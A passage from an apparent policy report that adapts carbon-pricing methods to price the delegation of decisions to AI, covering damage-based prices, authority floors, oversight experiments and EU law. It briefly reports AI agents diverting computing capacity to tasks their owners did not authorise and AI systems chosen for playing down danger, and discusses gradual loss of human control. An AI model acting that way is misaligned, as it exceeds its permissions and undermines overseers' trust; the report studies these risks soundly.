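The circular carbon price therefore affects the size of the headline benefit but not the conclusion that the plan is worthwhile. If the other estimates are right, the plan breaks even with carbon valued at zero, so any damage from emissions makes it a net gain. Even in the Committee's least favourable case for technology costs, in which offshore wind stays expensive, the plan would break even at about 8% of the official carbon values.

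The Committee also ran the calculation with the Canadian government's damage-based values, which range from £166 to £390 for 2050. This calculation is not circular, and it put the plan's benefits at 1.9 to 3.2 times its costs.

Neither result shows that the budget is set at the right level. The Committee compared its plan with making no further emissions cuts, and a plan can be worthwhile overall even if its most expensive measures are not. Some measures in 2050 could cost up to £409 a tonne, which is more than the highest Canadian value. The German Environment Agency's values for that year run from £355 to £881, and the measures would be justified at most values in that range. To test the level of the budget, the Committee would have to use damage-based values to compare it with slightly looser and stricter budgets.

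### Conditions for using a target price

A target-consistent price is defensible for a harm other than carbon emissions if the following conditions hold.

1. **Damage estimates are too uncertain to settle the decisions that officials face.** If all the credible estimates lead to the same choice, officials can use them directly.
2. **Harm rises steeply beyond some total, and people know roughly where.** If each unit does about the same harm whatever the total, a fixed price per unit will usually work better, even if it is a rough guess.
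3. **A body with the authority to set a limit has done so.** It should have compared what the limit would prevent with what it would cost, without using a price derived from the limit.
4. **People can measure the total, and a unit saved in one place can make up for a unit lost in another.** Otherwise there is no single price that applies everywhere.
5. **The limit is binding, achievable and enforced.** If people are going to exceed it anyway, each extra unit adds to the harm, and the price should reflect the damage.
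6. **Those subject to the limit control enough of the total to affect the outcome.** Britain cannot keep the world below a climate threshold alone, so its carbon price depends partly on other countries keeping their promises.
7. **Officials can observe what it costs to stay within the limit.** They also need to revise the price when their estimates prove wrong.
8. **Officials use the price only to decide how to meet the limit.** Whoever reviews the limit itself needs separate evidence about the harm, even if that evidence is only a wide range.

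## A delegation price based on estimated damage

The social cost of carbon follows a chain of effects: one more tonne adds to the gas in the air, the gas adds to warming, and warming causes losses. A damage-based delegation price would need a similar chain:

delegation price = rise in total delegation from one act × rise in the chance of control loss per unit of total delegation × value lost

This formula is based on an analogy with carbon pricing and is not an established method. If people lose control gradually, the middle term becomes the increase in how much control they lose.

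### From one act to total delegation

If a bank hands one loan decision to an AI system, total delegation rises by one decision, but this can lead to further delegation. In Meng's model, employers judge people against average output, so when some people use more AI, the rest have to use more to keep up. If the AI fails, people may use still more AI to fix the failure, because their output targets have not changed. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, describe a slower effect. Junior staff learn by doing routine work, so a firm that automates this work trains fewer people who could later check the AI.

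Knock-on effects can also offset an act's direct effect. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* concerns "diversion", in which AI agents spend computing capacity on tasks their owners did not authorise. In a numerical example with two industries, adding AI capacity to the first slightly reduces total diversion, because price changes draw agents in the second back to useful work. A small charge on AI capacity in the first industry therefore lowers people's welfare, while a charge in the second raises it. These results come from theory and simulation, so they show that one act can add more or less than one unit to the total, but not how much more or less.

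### From total delegation to control loss

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* divides this link into three steps, each of which needs its own evidence. Institutions transfer important authority to AI, people lose meaningful influence, and then they lose any realistic way of getting it back.

There is some evidence about the early steps. Meng cites a field experiment in which consultants who relied heavily on AI did worse than a control group on problems beyond the AI's abilities. This shows that people can trust AI too much on a given task, but not that they have permanently lost a skill, let alone the power to make decisions.

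The evidence for a point of no return is weaker. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* reports a simulation in which human institutions become unable to recover within 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 years with standard safeguards. But the simulation assumes that lost capacity leads to more delegation, which destroys more capacity, so it can only show what would follow if this loop existed.

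Economists have also made opposite assumptions about how risk grows. Meng assumes that each step towards dependence on AI adds more risk than the one before, because people share the same AI systems and fewer of them can catch errors. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* sets the chance of a common loss at 1 − e^(−ξX), where X is total diversion and ξ is a constant, so each unit of diversion adds less risk than the one before. This formula holds if incidents happen independently and any one of them can cause the loss. Both assumptions are plausible, and the delegation price depends heavily on which is closer to the truth.

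### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose people value avoiding a lasting loss of control at £1,000 trillion, or about £125,000 for each person alive. If they delegated every decision, the chance of such a loss would be 20%. People make a trillion decisions of equal weight, so delegating one decision adds a trillionth to the delegated share, s.

If the risk rises in proportion to the share, the chance of eventually losing control is 0.2 × s. One act then adds 0.2 trillionths to that chance:

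price = 0.2 × 10⁻¹² × £10¹⁵ = £200

The price is £200 whatever the share. If the risk instead rises with the fourth power of the share, s, the risk is 0.2 × s⁴ and its slope is 0.8 × s³. The price is then £6.40 at a share of 20% and about £410 at 80%. The table also includes a third curve, in which risk rises with the square root of the share, and so rises more slowly as the share grows.

| Risk rises with | Chance at 20% share | Price at 20% share | Chance at 80% share | Price at 80% share |
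|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square root of share | 8.9% | £224 | 17.9% | £112 |
| Share | 4% | £200 | 16% | £200 |
| Fourth power of share | 0.03% | £6.40 | 8.2% | £410 |

The three curves give the same risk at full delegation, but at a share of 20% the highest price is 35 times the lowest. In Newham, where the retention cost was about £90 per housing list, the council would keep the task with its staff at a price of £200 and use the tool at £6.40. (This treats each list as one of the trillion decisions.)

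The price of £6.40 also depends on total delegation staying near 20%, or on the council being able to take the task back easily. If the council abolishes the caseworkers' posts and the world later delegates 80% of its decisions, the council's delegation will still be in place when each delegation adds £410 of expected harm. Britain's early carbon values had a similar weakness, because officials had to guess what the rest of the world would emit.

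### Why current data cannot identify the curve

A lasting loss of control can happen only once, and it has not happened yet. A world that settles at a delegated share of 20% has a 96% chance of never losing control under the proportional curve and a 99.97% chance under the fourth-power curve. If that world never loses control, someone who began by thinking the two curves equally likely should raise their probability for the fourth-power curve from 50% to 51%. At a delegated share of 80%, the same outcome would raise it to only 52%.

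A long period without a crisis could even mislead people. In Meng's model, people judge the risk of an AI failure by how often failures have happened. Each year without a crisis reassures them, so they rely more on AI, and the true risk grows. This result depends on people being unable to see how much ability they have lost, so regular tests of what staff can do without AI would be more useful than a record of past crises.

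Small losses of control are a poor guide to large ones. If a council can no longer run its own housing service, courts, voters and neighbouring councils can still help put it right. Its experience is therefore weak evidence about a world in which those institutions have delegated their decisions too. Climate economists have a similar problem when they use hot summers to predict the effects of 4°C of warming, but temperature is easier to measure than loss of control.

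Delegation has no agreed unit. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that there is no single accepted measure of either AI's capabilities or society's capacity to control them. The choice of unit can change the shape of the risk curve. Suppose the risk is proportional to the authority that people hand over, and they delegate their least important decisions first. The risk will seem to rise slowly at first and then steeply if researchers count decisions, but in a straight line if they weight each decision by its importance.

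### What people would lose

Climate economists express most damage as lost income, but people could lose control without becoming poorer. Kulveit and colleagues use the term "relative disempowerment" for cases where people keep their wealth while their influence over the economy shrinks, a change that rapid growth may hide. A damage function that measured only output might record this loss of influence as a gain.

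*Artificial General Intelligence and the End of Human Employment* (2025) instead measures human economic power as people's share of all labour income, including what AI earns. The paper assumes the fall in wages that drives this measure rather than estimating it. The measure also leaves out other sources of power, since people who earn nothing from work could still own companies, vote and tax AI profits.

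Another approach would be to ask people what they would pay to avoid losing control, but there is no obvious reason why the answer should be £125,000 a person rather than £12,500 or £1.25 million. The price changes in proportion to this value. On the proportional curve, £125,000 gives a price of £200, while £12,500 would give £20 and £1.25 million would give £2,000.

### Whether delegation is harmful

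Economists disagree about how much damage further warming will do, but few doubt that it will do more harm than good. With delegation to AI, people disagree even about whether it is harmful on balance. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes by a critic of the idea, argues that aligned AI, meaning AI that reliably pursues what people want, could make better decisions than people do. On this view, refusing to hand over control could be "a grave mistake", much like leaving important decisions to a ten-year-old.

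The delegation calculation already includes some of this benefit. If AI makes better decisions for a council, the council gives up more by keeping the task with people, so its retention cost is higher. The delegation price falls only if delegation also helps outsiders, for example by making war or pandemics less likely.

On the proportional curve, each percentage point of risk at full delegation adds £10 to the price. If full delegation also reduced the chance of an equally costly disaster by 25 percentage points, the price would be −£50, so the government should subsidise delegation.

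The critic also doubts that people would lose control to aligned AI, because they would still own capital and could tax what AI earned. Political leaders and company heads could get truthful advice from AI and would see the danger coming, and a slow process would leave them time to respond. The critic guesses that if researchers solve alignment, a world in which everyone loses power is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

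But the critic finds it much more convincing that most people would lose power while a few owners and officials kept it. For most people, that would also be a loss of control, so the disagreement is mainly about whether AI will be aligned, and with whose wishes.

Some people would object to losing control even if the decisions were excellent, and better data cannot settle their disagreement with people who care only about results. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (2023) argues that a community governs itself only if it understands why decisions are made, which could be extremely difficult when an AI system follows a long-term plan. If an AI system allocated Newham's housing perfectly but no resident or officer could question the result, people who value self-government would see a loss, while people who care only about who gets a home would not.

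### When the loss changes the people who value it

Losing control to AI might change how much people want control, whereas the victims of a flood in 2100 will still want dry houses. *When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) predicts that institutions will come to prefer AI's faster decisions and that society will then resist decisions made by humans.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* describes a similar change in trying to build the best version of the argument it criticises. In that version, people who profit from AI adopt beliefs that justify what they are doing. They decide that AI may spend resources on its own goals, say they do not care what happens in 20 years, and choose AI systems that play down the danger.

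Suppose people today would pay £125,000 each to keep control, but a generation that grew up with delegation would pay only £12,500. On the proportional curve, the price would fall from £200 to £20, although each act would take away as much control as before. Delegation would therefore appear less harmful the more it reduced the value people place on control.

Perrier argues that people benefit less from satisfying a preference induced by someone else than from satisfying one they formed themselves, and therefore counts unpriced influence over people's beliefs and preferences as an external cost. But the proof that markets are efficient applies only to comparisons between outcomes under the same institutions, and losing human control changes the institutions.

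Officials could avoid the problem by using only the values people hold today. This would give a stable price, but people may overrate the arrangements they know. It could also contribute to the opposite danger that *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* describes, where AI systems keep following the values of 2026 after people's views have changed. It might be better to ask people who have lived both with and without delegation and can still refuse it, though someone would have to decide who qualified.

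The institutions that produce the estimates can also change. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* takes some of its parameters from AI models' answers because data are lacking. That is reasonable in an exploratory exercise, but a government that did the same to price delegation would be delegating part of the damage estimate to AI.

### What existing models price

Lehr and Restrepo (2025), in *Price of Intelligence*, a working paper from the International Monetary Fund, ask what a socially minded AI monopoly should charge. Their rule is

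(price − marginal cost) ÷ price = M ÷ ε

Here ε measures how strongly customers cut back when the price rises. M is 1 for a firm that wants only profit, and 0 for one that wants only to make the economy as productive as possible. Concern about workers' lost wages can raise M above 1.

Lehr and Restrepo applied the rule to AI that could replace human labour in each of 525 US jobs at half the cost. A firm that valued both profit and welfare should charge less than the most profitable price, because wider access to AI was worth more than the harm to workers. A firm that valued profit and stable wages should at first charge more than the most profitable price. They count harm to workers but set existential risk aside, and their formula has no term for loss of control.

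Monopoly pricing still affects how a government would charge for delegation. Suppose an AI service costs £10 to provide and sells for £20. The £10 markup already discourages customers from delegating. If the delegation price were also £10, adding a charge on top of the markup would discourage them too much.

Other models come closer to pricing the spread of AI itself, but most of them count different harms:

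- **Unchecked output.** Catalini and colleagues are concerned with AI work that does well on measurable targets but not on what people actually wanted. They warn that human agency could decay as a result. Their main remedy for the external cost is legal liability, which would have firms pay for the harm they cause. But liability depends on courts that can enforce it, so it suits a badly designed bridge better than a loss of control that weakens the courts.
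- **Security breaches.** *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026) counts losses that fall on outsiders when attackers breach a firm's AI. A planner who included those losses would deploy the same amount of AI as the firm, or less. Control loss is not among them.
- **Lost output and skill.** Meng's tax has three parts: the extra risk of a crisis multiplied by the loss it would cause, society's reduced ability to check AI's work, and the pressure on others to use more AI. The first part has the same form as a damage-based delegation price, but the loss is one of output. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* also prices a common loss of output.
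- **Lost autonomy.** Perrier defines a corrective price for one party's effect on another's autonomy. This comes closest to including control loss, but Perrier gives no figure and treats each affected person separately, whereas control loss is a decline in what people can do together.

### The case for a rough estimate

A government that leaves control loss out of its appraisals in effect prices it at zero, and uncertainty is no better a reason for doing that than it is with carbon. Suppose an official gives the fourth-power curve a 90% chance of being right and the proportional curve 10%. At a delegated share of 20%, the weighted average price is about £26, four times the price from the fourth-power curve alone. The official would have to be very sure that the risk starts low to ignore it now. The official should also give some weight to the possibility that delegation makes the world safer,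 which would lower the average, and those weights would also be guesses.

A wide price range can still settle some decisions. If the price is between £6.40 and £410, a delegation that saves £1,000 should go ahead and one that saves £2 should not. Newham's £90 falls within the range, so the range would not settle that case. Faivre and Cen note that a tax set below the true external cost leaves the rest of that cost unpriced. Such a tax would still discourage delegations that bring hardly any benefit.

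Asking for estimates also shows which assumptions matter. In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, four AI models supplied twelve assessments. Their central estimates of the chance of a common loss if agents diverted a tenth of their capacity ranged from 0.5% to 2.5%, and their upper estimates ranged from 8% to 30%. With the central values, the common risk added very little to diversion. But one combination of values within a single response's range produced three possible outcomes, some much worse than others.

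A government could put similar questions to human experts, as Pindyck proposed for climate change. It would need to ask how the risk changes as delegation grows, not just how large it is. As the delegated share rises from 20% to 30%, the proportional curve adds 2 percentage points of risk and the fourth-power curve adds 0.13. Both curves reach a 20% risk at full delegation, so an expert who gave only that figure would leave the price undetermined.

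Rough estimates may be more useful for choosing a limit than for pricing single acts. Suppose a government could hold delegation at 50% instead of letting it reach 80%. In the worked example, the lower risk would be worth £37 trillion on the square-root curve, £60 trillion on the proportional curve and £69 trillion on the fourth-power curve. These figures differ by less than a factor of two, while the prices at a share of 20% differ by a factor of 35. The figures are close partly because all three curves give a 20% risk at full delegation. But if experts could agree even roughly on that risk, a government could compare the value of a limit with what people would give up by making those decisions themselves.

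## Whether a minimum of human decision authority can work like a carbon budget

To limit delegation, a government needs to measure how much has taken place. A carbon budget measures emissions in tonnes. Officials can count them, add them up and let a tonne saved in one place make up for a tonne emitted in another. Scientists can link the total to warming, and engineers know many ways to reduce it. There is no established method for setting a minimum of human decision authority, so a sensible first step is to check whether that authority shares these five properties.

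### Comparing authority with a tonne of carbon

Even counting tonnes involves a convention. Britain's budgets cover several greenhouse gases, and officials count a tonne of methane as about 28 tonnes of carbon dioxide because they compare the two gases' warming over 100 years. If they compared it over 20 years, the figure would be about three times as high. But everyone can use the same conversion rate, and the gases can be measured.

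Decisions are harder to count than carbon emissions. When Newham's Domus tool ranks 20 households for a flat, that could count as one decision or 20. An AI agent that arranges a repair may take hundreds of small steps, and a firm that wanted to report less delegation could record them all as one decision. Officials could weight each decision by how many people it affects, how much it matters to them and how hard it is to reverse, but they would have no physical measurement to start from. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of economic output separately from the shares of labour and capital. They also note that many social systems have no outside reference point for measuring how well those systems serve people.

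A carbon budget can add up emissions because a tonne of carbon dioxide causes about the same warming wherever it is emitted. Authority does not add up this way, because the loss from delegating one task can depend on which others have already been delegated. Suppose a council could delegate both the ranking of households and the handling of complaints about the ranking. If it delegates only one, a person doing the other can still notice mistakes, but if it delegates both, nobody can. The second delegation therefore takes away more authority than the first, whichever task goes first.

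The third property, that one unit can replace another, causes the most trouble. Suppose a country makes a million decisions about whether an email is spam and one about whether to launch nuclear weapons. If every decision counts equally, a 40% floor lets AI make the launch decision as long as people sort 400,001 of the emails. The same floor forbids the country from automating all its spam filtering, even if people keep the launch decision.

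Weights do not fully solve this. If the launch decision counts as much as a billion emails, people can still make up for delegating it by sorting a billion emails themselves. An infinite weight would prevent this, but then no other decision would affect the total. It is better to leave such decisions out of the budget and forbid their delegation, as governments banned leaded petrol instead of setting a price on it.

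The spam decisions also carry some risk. One filter may make all million of them, and whoever controls its rules could block a political party's emails with a single change. Most of the authority lies in setting the rules, so a country could keep that authority even if people sorted no emails.

A carbon budget's biggest advantage over a minimum of human decision authority is its link to harm, because warming rises almost in proportion to total carbon dioxide emissions. At 0.45°C per 1,000 billion tonnes, a world willing to accept another 0.3°C can emit about 670 billion tonnes more. Nobody can do this calculation for delegation. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* assumes a point of no return in its model rather than finding one. A parliament could still choose a minimum by judgement, as Baumol and Oates recommended for river pollution, but it would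 not know how much safety that minimum provided.

Authority does better on the last property, because organisations have several ways to keep more of it. They can keep some cases for staff to do by hand, or use AI to help people decide instead of letting it decide for them. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested the second approach on debt cases in which a court can rule for the creditor because the debtor never responded. Reviewers checked whether the paperwork met a list of requirements. With an AI assistant that supplied citations, they made 47–62% fewer errors on three of the requirements and took 24–34% less time. Time savings of that size would let the same staff decide roughly 30–50% more cases.

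### Formal and effective authority

If an official approves every AI recommendation without reading it, a count of formal decisions would put human authority at 100%, although the AI decides everything. The approval rate cannot be used to detect this, because a careful official who reads every case and finds the AI right each time would also approve 100% of its recommendations.

A better test is to put deliberately wrong recommendations in the official's queue. If the official stops 30 out of 100 of these, a simple measure would count 100 formal decisions as 30 units of effective authority. This measure is crude, since officials may catch obvious errors and miss the ones that matter. The test resembles a condition that *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls "tracking", which requires a system's behaviour to respond to the human's reasons.

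Recent experiments suggest that human reviewers often fail to filter out bad advice. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring or lending decisions. Some received recommendations from an AI designed to be fair, and others from one that discriminated. Participants were equally likely to follow either AI, doing so in about 55% of cases. The fair AI reduced gender bias in the final decisions but not nationality bias.

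EU Policy Lab (2024), a European Commission team, reported that participants largely ignored the AI's advice, in line with their own prejudices, so they were not simply rubber-stamping it. If each choice was between two candidates, people who ignored the AI completely would still have agreed with it about half the time. Participants had plenty of effective authority and used it to discriminate. An authority floor can therefore keep people in charge of decisions but cannot ensure that they decide well.

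AI advice can also change people's judgement without changing how often they are right. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026), participants who saw recommendations said yes more readily than those who saw none, who demanded strong evidence first. The standards of those who saw recommendations also shifted during the experiment. Overall performance stayed the same, so a test that measured only accuracy would have missed the effect. A test with planted errors might miss it too, unless it recorded false alarms as well as the errors people caught.

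*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* reviews older studies with mixed results. Flight crews followed automated recommendations they would not have made themselves, and cross-checked less when the automation was present. Dermatologists became less accurate when they saw a wrong answer from an AI. Judges in Kentucky, however, adjusted to a risk-scoring tool at first and then drifted back towards their old habits, so effective authority can evidently return without any change in the rules.

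Speed makes review harder. Domus takes under three seconds to produce a list, so it could produce at least 8,400 in a seven-hour day. An officer who spent five minutes on each could check 84, so checking them all would take 100 officers. Newham needs far fewer lists, but a bank might process that many applications. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* warns that case-by-case review "degrades into rubber-stamping under throughput". Its remedies include having reviewers record their own judgement before seeing the AI's, asking them to justify agreement as well as disagreement, and auditing a sample of approvals. These should increase effective authority, but they take time, which raises the retention cost.

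It also matters whose authority the floor protects. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) argues that debates about oversight focus too much on the official using the AI. The person whose home, job or treatment is at stake also needs to be able to understand, question and reshape the decision. A country could meet a high floor with a few thousand well-trained officials while everyone else lost their say in the decisions that affect them.

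### Share, amount or capacity

An authority floor could protect a share of all decisions, an absolute amount, or the capacity to take decisions back. The choice matters most when the total amount of decision-making grows. Suppose people make all of a country's decisions today, which add up to 100 weighted units. AI then makes decisions so easy to produce that the total rises to 1,000.

| Floor | Human units required when the total is 100 | Human units required when the total is 1,000 | Largest delegated share when the total is 1,000 |
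|---|---|---|---|
| 40 units | 40 | 40 | 96% |
| 40% of decisions | 40 | 400 | 60% |
| Capacity to take back 40 units | Enough for practice | Enough for practice | Close to 100% |

People may be unable to supply 400 units. If they have time for only 100, a 40% floor caps the total at 250, because 100 is 40% of 250. AI could then make no more than 150 units of decisions, however useful additional ones would be. If AI assistance let people decide 50% more cases, as the best results in the court study imply, the cap would rise to 375.

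An absolute floor of 40 units is much easier to meet, but it may protect little. If the 40 units include choosing the government, appointing judges and writing the rules that AI systems follow, people might still steer the other 960. They will not be able to if the 40 units are all minor decisions, such as issuing parking permits. Even keeping the important decisions can leave people with little control. Kulveit and colleagues describe politicians who formally make the laws but depend on AI to advise them which laws to pass, draft the text and explain what existing law means.

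A capacity floor lets people delegate nearly everything, as long as they can take it back. That requires trained staff, institutions that can function without the AI, and the legal power to end the arrangement and recover the data. A council could test this by switching the system off for a week and checking whether residents still get housed. This kind of floor fits the gradual disempowerment argument best, because a loss of control that people can undo is much less serious than a permanent one.

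Its weakness is that people may have the capacity and never use it. They might not notice a problem, or a council might be unable to afford the switch back while its neighbours keep the cheaper system. Capacity that is enough when one system fails may also not be enough when many fail at once. Suppose ten councils share a reserve team of 20 caseworkers, enough to run one housing service. The team is adequate if the councils' AI systems fail at different times, but not if all ten use the same product and it fails everywhere on the same day.

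### How authority recovers

Each tonne a country emits uses up part of its carbon budget, and taking the gas back out of the air is expensive. Delegation uses up nothing by itself, since a council that hands over its housing lists on Monday can take them back on Friday and be no worse off.

The loss comes later, as skills, institutions or legal powers decay. Suppose a council starts with 100 points of capacity to run its housing service by hand, and loses a tenth of what remains each year without practice:

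capacity next year = 0.9 × capacity this year + points restored by practice

With no practice, capacity falls to 48 points after seven years. If officers build enough lists by hand to restore 5 points a year, it settles at 50, because the 5 points they lose each year equal the 5 they regain. To stay above a floor of 80, they need to restore 8 points a year. (The numbers are invented, and measuring real rates of decay would take regular drills.)

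The council therefore needs enough practice to offset the decay, and does not have to ration a fixed total of delegation over time. Some losses do not fit this equation and are closer to emitting a tonne of carbon, because they are hard to reverse. Officers can relearn a skill in months, but a council that has sold its records system or signed a 20-year contract may be unable to undo that at any reasonable cost.

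### The safe minimum standard

In 1952 Siegfried von Ciriacy-Wantrup, an economist at Berkeley, observed that fish stocks, soils and wild species can recover from heavy use unless they fall into a "critical zone", where the decline becomes impossible or too expensive to reverse. He proposed a safe minimum standard to keep resources out of that zone. In 1978 Richard Bishop applied the idea to endangered species, arguing that society should keep the minimum unless the cost is unacceptably high.

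A safe minimum standard fits human authority better than a carbon budget does. It applies to a stock that renews itself, as skills do with practice, and it does not require anyone to estimate the value of what society would lose. Bishop's condition also allows an exception if the floor proves ruinously expensive, which a fixed budget does not.

The economic argument for the standard rests on avoiding the worst outcome. Suppose keeping enough trained staff costs a council £1 million, and an AI failure without them would cost £50 million. Keeping the staff reduces the most the council can lose from £50 million to £1 million, so a council that wants to minimise its worst possible loss would keep them.

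Critics could object that the standard ignores probability. If the chance of a £50 million failure is one in 1,000, the expected loss is only £50,000, and the staff look like a waste of money. Defenders of the standard would reply that nobody knows the probability, as Stern, Stiglitz and Taylor argue about climate change.

Richard Ready and Bishop found a more awkward problem in 1991. The reasoning works if people know that what they preserve would help and are unsure only whether they will need it, but it fails if they are sure they will need help and unsure whether what they preserve will provide it. Suppose the council's AI is certain to fail but the staff may be unable to take over. The worst case with the staff then costs £51 million, because the council pays for them and suffers the failure anyway. The worst case without them costs £50 million, so under the same rule the council should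 now let them go. The argument for an authority floor therefore depends on evidence that people could actually take over, and the oversight experiments leave that in doubt.

The critical zone is even more uncertain for human authority than for a species. Biologists can count a fish stock and have watched other stocks collapse, but nobody has watched a modern state lose the ability to govern itself without machines. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* proposes that some important decisions should always require human deliberation, even where AI would decide better, because people lose the ability to deliberate if they stop doing it. This is in effect a safe minimum standard, although its critical zone is a guess.

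### Separate floors for separate domains

A government could set separate floors for courts, welfare and the armed forces. Decisions would be easier to weight within each domain, since one housing allocation resembles another far more than it resembles a prison sentence. Separate floors would also stop a government from making up for an automated court by having people process more parking permits.

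The drawback is the same as with Britain's separate prices for traded and non-traded emissions: some parts of the economy pay much more than others for the last unit. With carbon this difference was wasteful, but with authority it may be justified, because keeping more human control of a country's buses would not make up for losing human control of its courts.

Separate floors could still fail together. Kulveit and colleagues argue that a loss of human influence in one domain tends to spread, because whoever gains power there can use it elsewhere. They give the example of tobacco companies, which used their wealth for decades to influence both governments and public attitudes. An AI-run industry that met its own floor could lobby to lower the floor for its regulator. Courts, elections, auditors and the press therefore need stricter floors than the number of decisions they make would suggest,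 because people use them to correct problems in other domains.

A government can also divide its floors too finely. If it set floors for thousands of domains, it would be writing a rule for nearly every kind of decision, and the savings from letting people choose where to keep authority would disappear. A short list of decisions that AI may never make, plus perhaps a dozen floors for broad domains, would keep most of the protection.

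### Legal minimums in Europe

European law already protects some human authority. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, *Automated individual decision-making, including profiling*, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. In cases of contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

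The rule's scope depends on the word "solely". The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling* describes processing as automated when it happens without human intervention, which could exclude decisions that an official approves without reading. European regulators partly close this gap in their guidelines by asking for meaningful oversight from someone with the authority to change the decision. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice also held that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily.

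Article 22 remains in force in the EU, but Articles 22A to 22D have replaced it in Britain, according to Eduverse's *Automated individual decision-making*. The European Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal would turn the right in Article 22 into a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. Under the proposal, a company could use the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision. The EU's data protection authorities want to keep the ban in principle, and a February statement from EDPB and EDPS (2026) asked for clearer wording. National governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. White reported in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that talks on a final text cannot start until the European Parliament has settled its own position.

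The EU's AI Act instead regulates the system. It treats certain uses of AI as high-risk, including many in hiring, credit and public benefits. *Article 14*, in the European Commission's text as of July 2026, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias (the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output), override the output "in any particular situation" and stop the system. For some systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for policing and border control.

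These duties do not apply yet. A 2026 amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). The duty on automation bias may also prove weak. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the law puts the burden mainly on the companies that provide AI, although task design and the work setting also cause the bias. For example, a provider can warn a council's officers about over-reliance but cannot reduce their caseload.

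Neither article limits total delegation. Article 22 gives each person a right to challenge an individual decision, and Article 14 sets requirements for each system. A council could run 500 high-risk systems, each with a trained overseer and a working stop button, and comply fully while AI made the first judgement in every case. Limits on exhaust fumes have the same weakness, because total emissions rise by half if cars become half as polluting but people drive three times as far.

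The stop button protects part of what a capacity floor would cover, since people can switch the system off. But Article 14 only requires the system to halt safely and doesn't require the council to employ anyone who could do the work afterwards. To limit the total, a law would have to make permission for each new system depend on how many were already running and whether people could still manage without them.

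## Calculating a delegation price from the minimum

If a parliament chose an authority floor, officials could derive a price from it much as they derive a target-consistent carbon value from a carbon budget. They would rank decisions by retention cost and keep decisions with people, starting with the lowest-cost ones, until they met the floor. The delegation price would be the retention cost of the last decision kept.

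No published work appears to derive a delegation price this way. The derivation below is new and modeled on carbon values, and its numbers are only illustrative.

### The derivation

Suppose a country's decisions fall into several classes, numbered i = 1, 2, 3 and so on. All quantities refer to one year's decisions.

- aᵢ is the amount of human decision authority in class i, in units weighted by importance.
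- dᵢ is the number of those units that people delegate to AI, between zero and aᵢ.
- rᵢ is the retention cost per unit.
- F is the authority floor, in the same units.
- p is the multiplier on the floor, which turns out to be the delegation price.

The government wants the largest total gain from delegation, Σ rᵢdᵢ, while people keep at least F units. As with carbon, Lagrange's method adds the constraint to the total, with a weight of p per unit:

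Σ rᵢdᵢ + p × (Σ (aᵢ − dᵢ) − F)

Delegating one more unit from class i changes this sum by rᵢ − p. The best plan therefore delegates every class with a retention cost above p, keeps every class with a cost below p, and splits the class whose cost equals p. An act that hands over q units has a total retention cost of R = r × q, so this is the same as the rule from the start of the report, which is to delegate when R > p × q.

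| Class of decision | Units | Retention cost per unit | Units people keep at a floor of 40 | Units people keep at a floor of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Community garden plots | 30 | £1 | 30 | 30 |
| School places | 20 | £4 | 10 | 20 |
| Planning permission | 25 | £10 | 0 | 10 |
| Benefit claims | 25 | £40 | 0 | 0 |

At a floor of 40, the last unit people keep is a school place, so the price is £4 and the floor costs the country £70 in lost gains. Lowering the floor to 39 would save £4. At a floor of 60, the price is £10 and the total cost is £210.

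Other researchers have used the same mathematics for different problems. *Minimal Oversight* (Azevedo, 2026) minimises the burden of oversight subject to a target for the quality of the work, so its multiplier measures how much that burden rises with the quality target, not with the level of human authority. *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026) attaches multipliers to an organisation's limits on risk, uncertainty and human intervention. *Learning to Defer in Congested Systems* (2024) belongs to a field that studies when an algorithm should pass a decision to a human expert whose time is scarce. This research mostly tries to use human involvement sparingly, whereas an authority floor requires a minimum of it.

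### When AI improves

If AI improves and every retention cost triples, the price at a floor of 40 rises from £4 to £12. People keep the same decisions, but meeting the floor costs £210 instead of £70. A damage-based price would change only if better AI also changed the harm from delegation.

Better technology usually makes a carbon target cheaper to meet, as when the electric vans in the four-option example fell in price. Here the floor restricts the technology that is improving, so progress makes the floor more expensive. Catalini and colleagues expect the cost of automating a task to keep falling with the cost of computing, while the cost of checking the result depends on human time. If they are right, the price of a fixed floor will rise.

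AI progress affects the price only if it changes which decision is the last one people keep, or what keeping it costs. If AI became three times as useful for benefit claims alone, the price at a floor of 40 would stay at £4, because AI already handles all of them. If the cost of keeping decisions about garden plots rose from £1 to £20, people would keep school places and most planning decisions instead, and the price would rise to £10.

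### Where people would keep control

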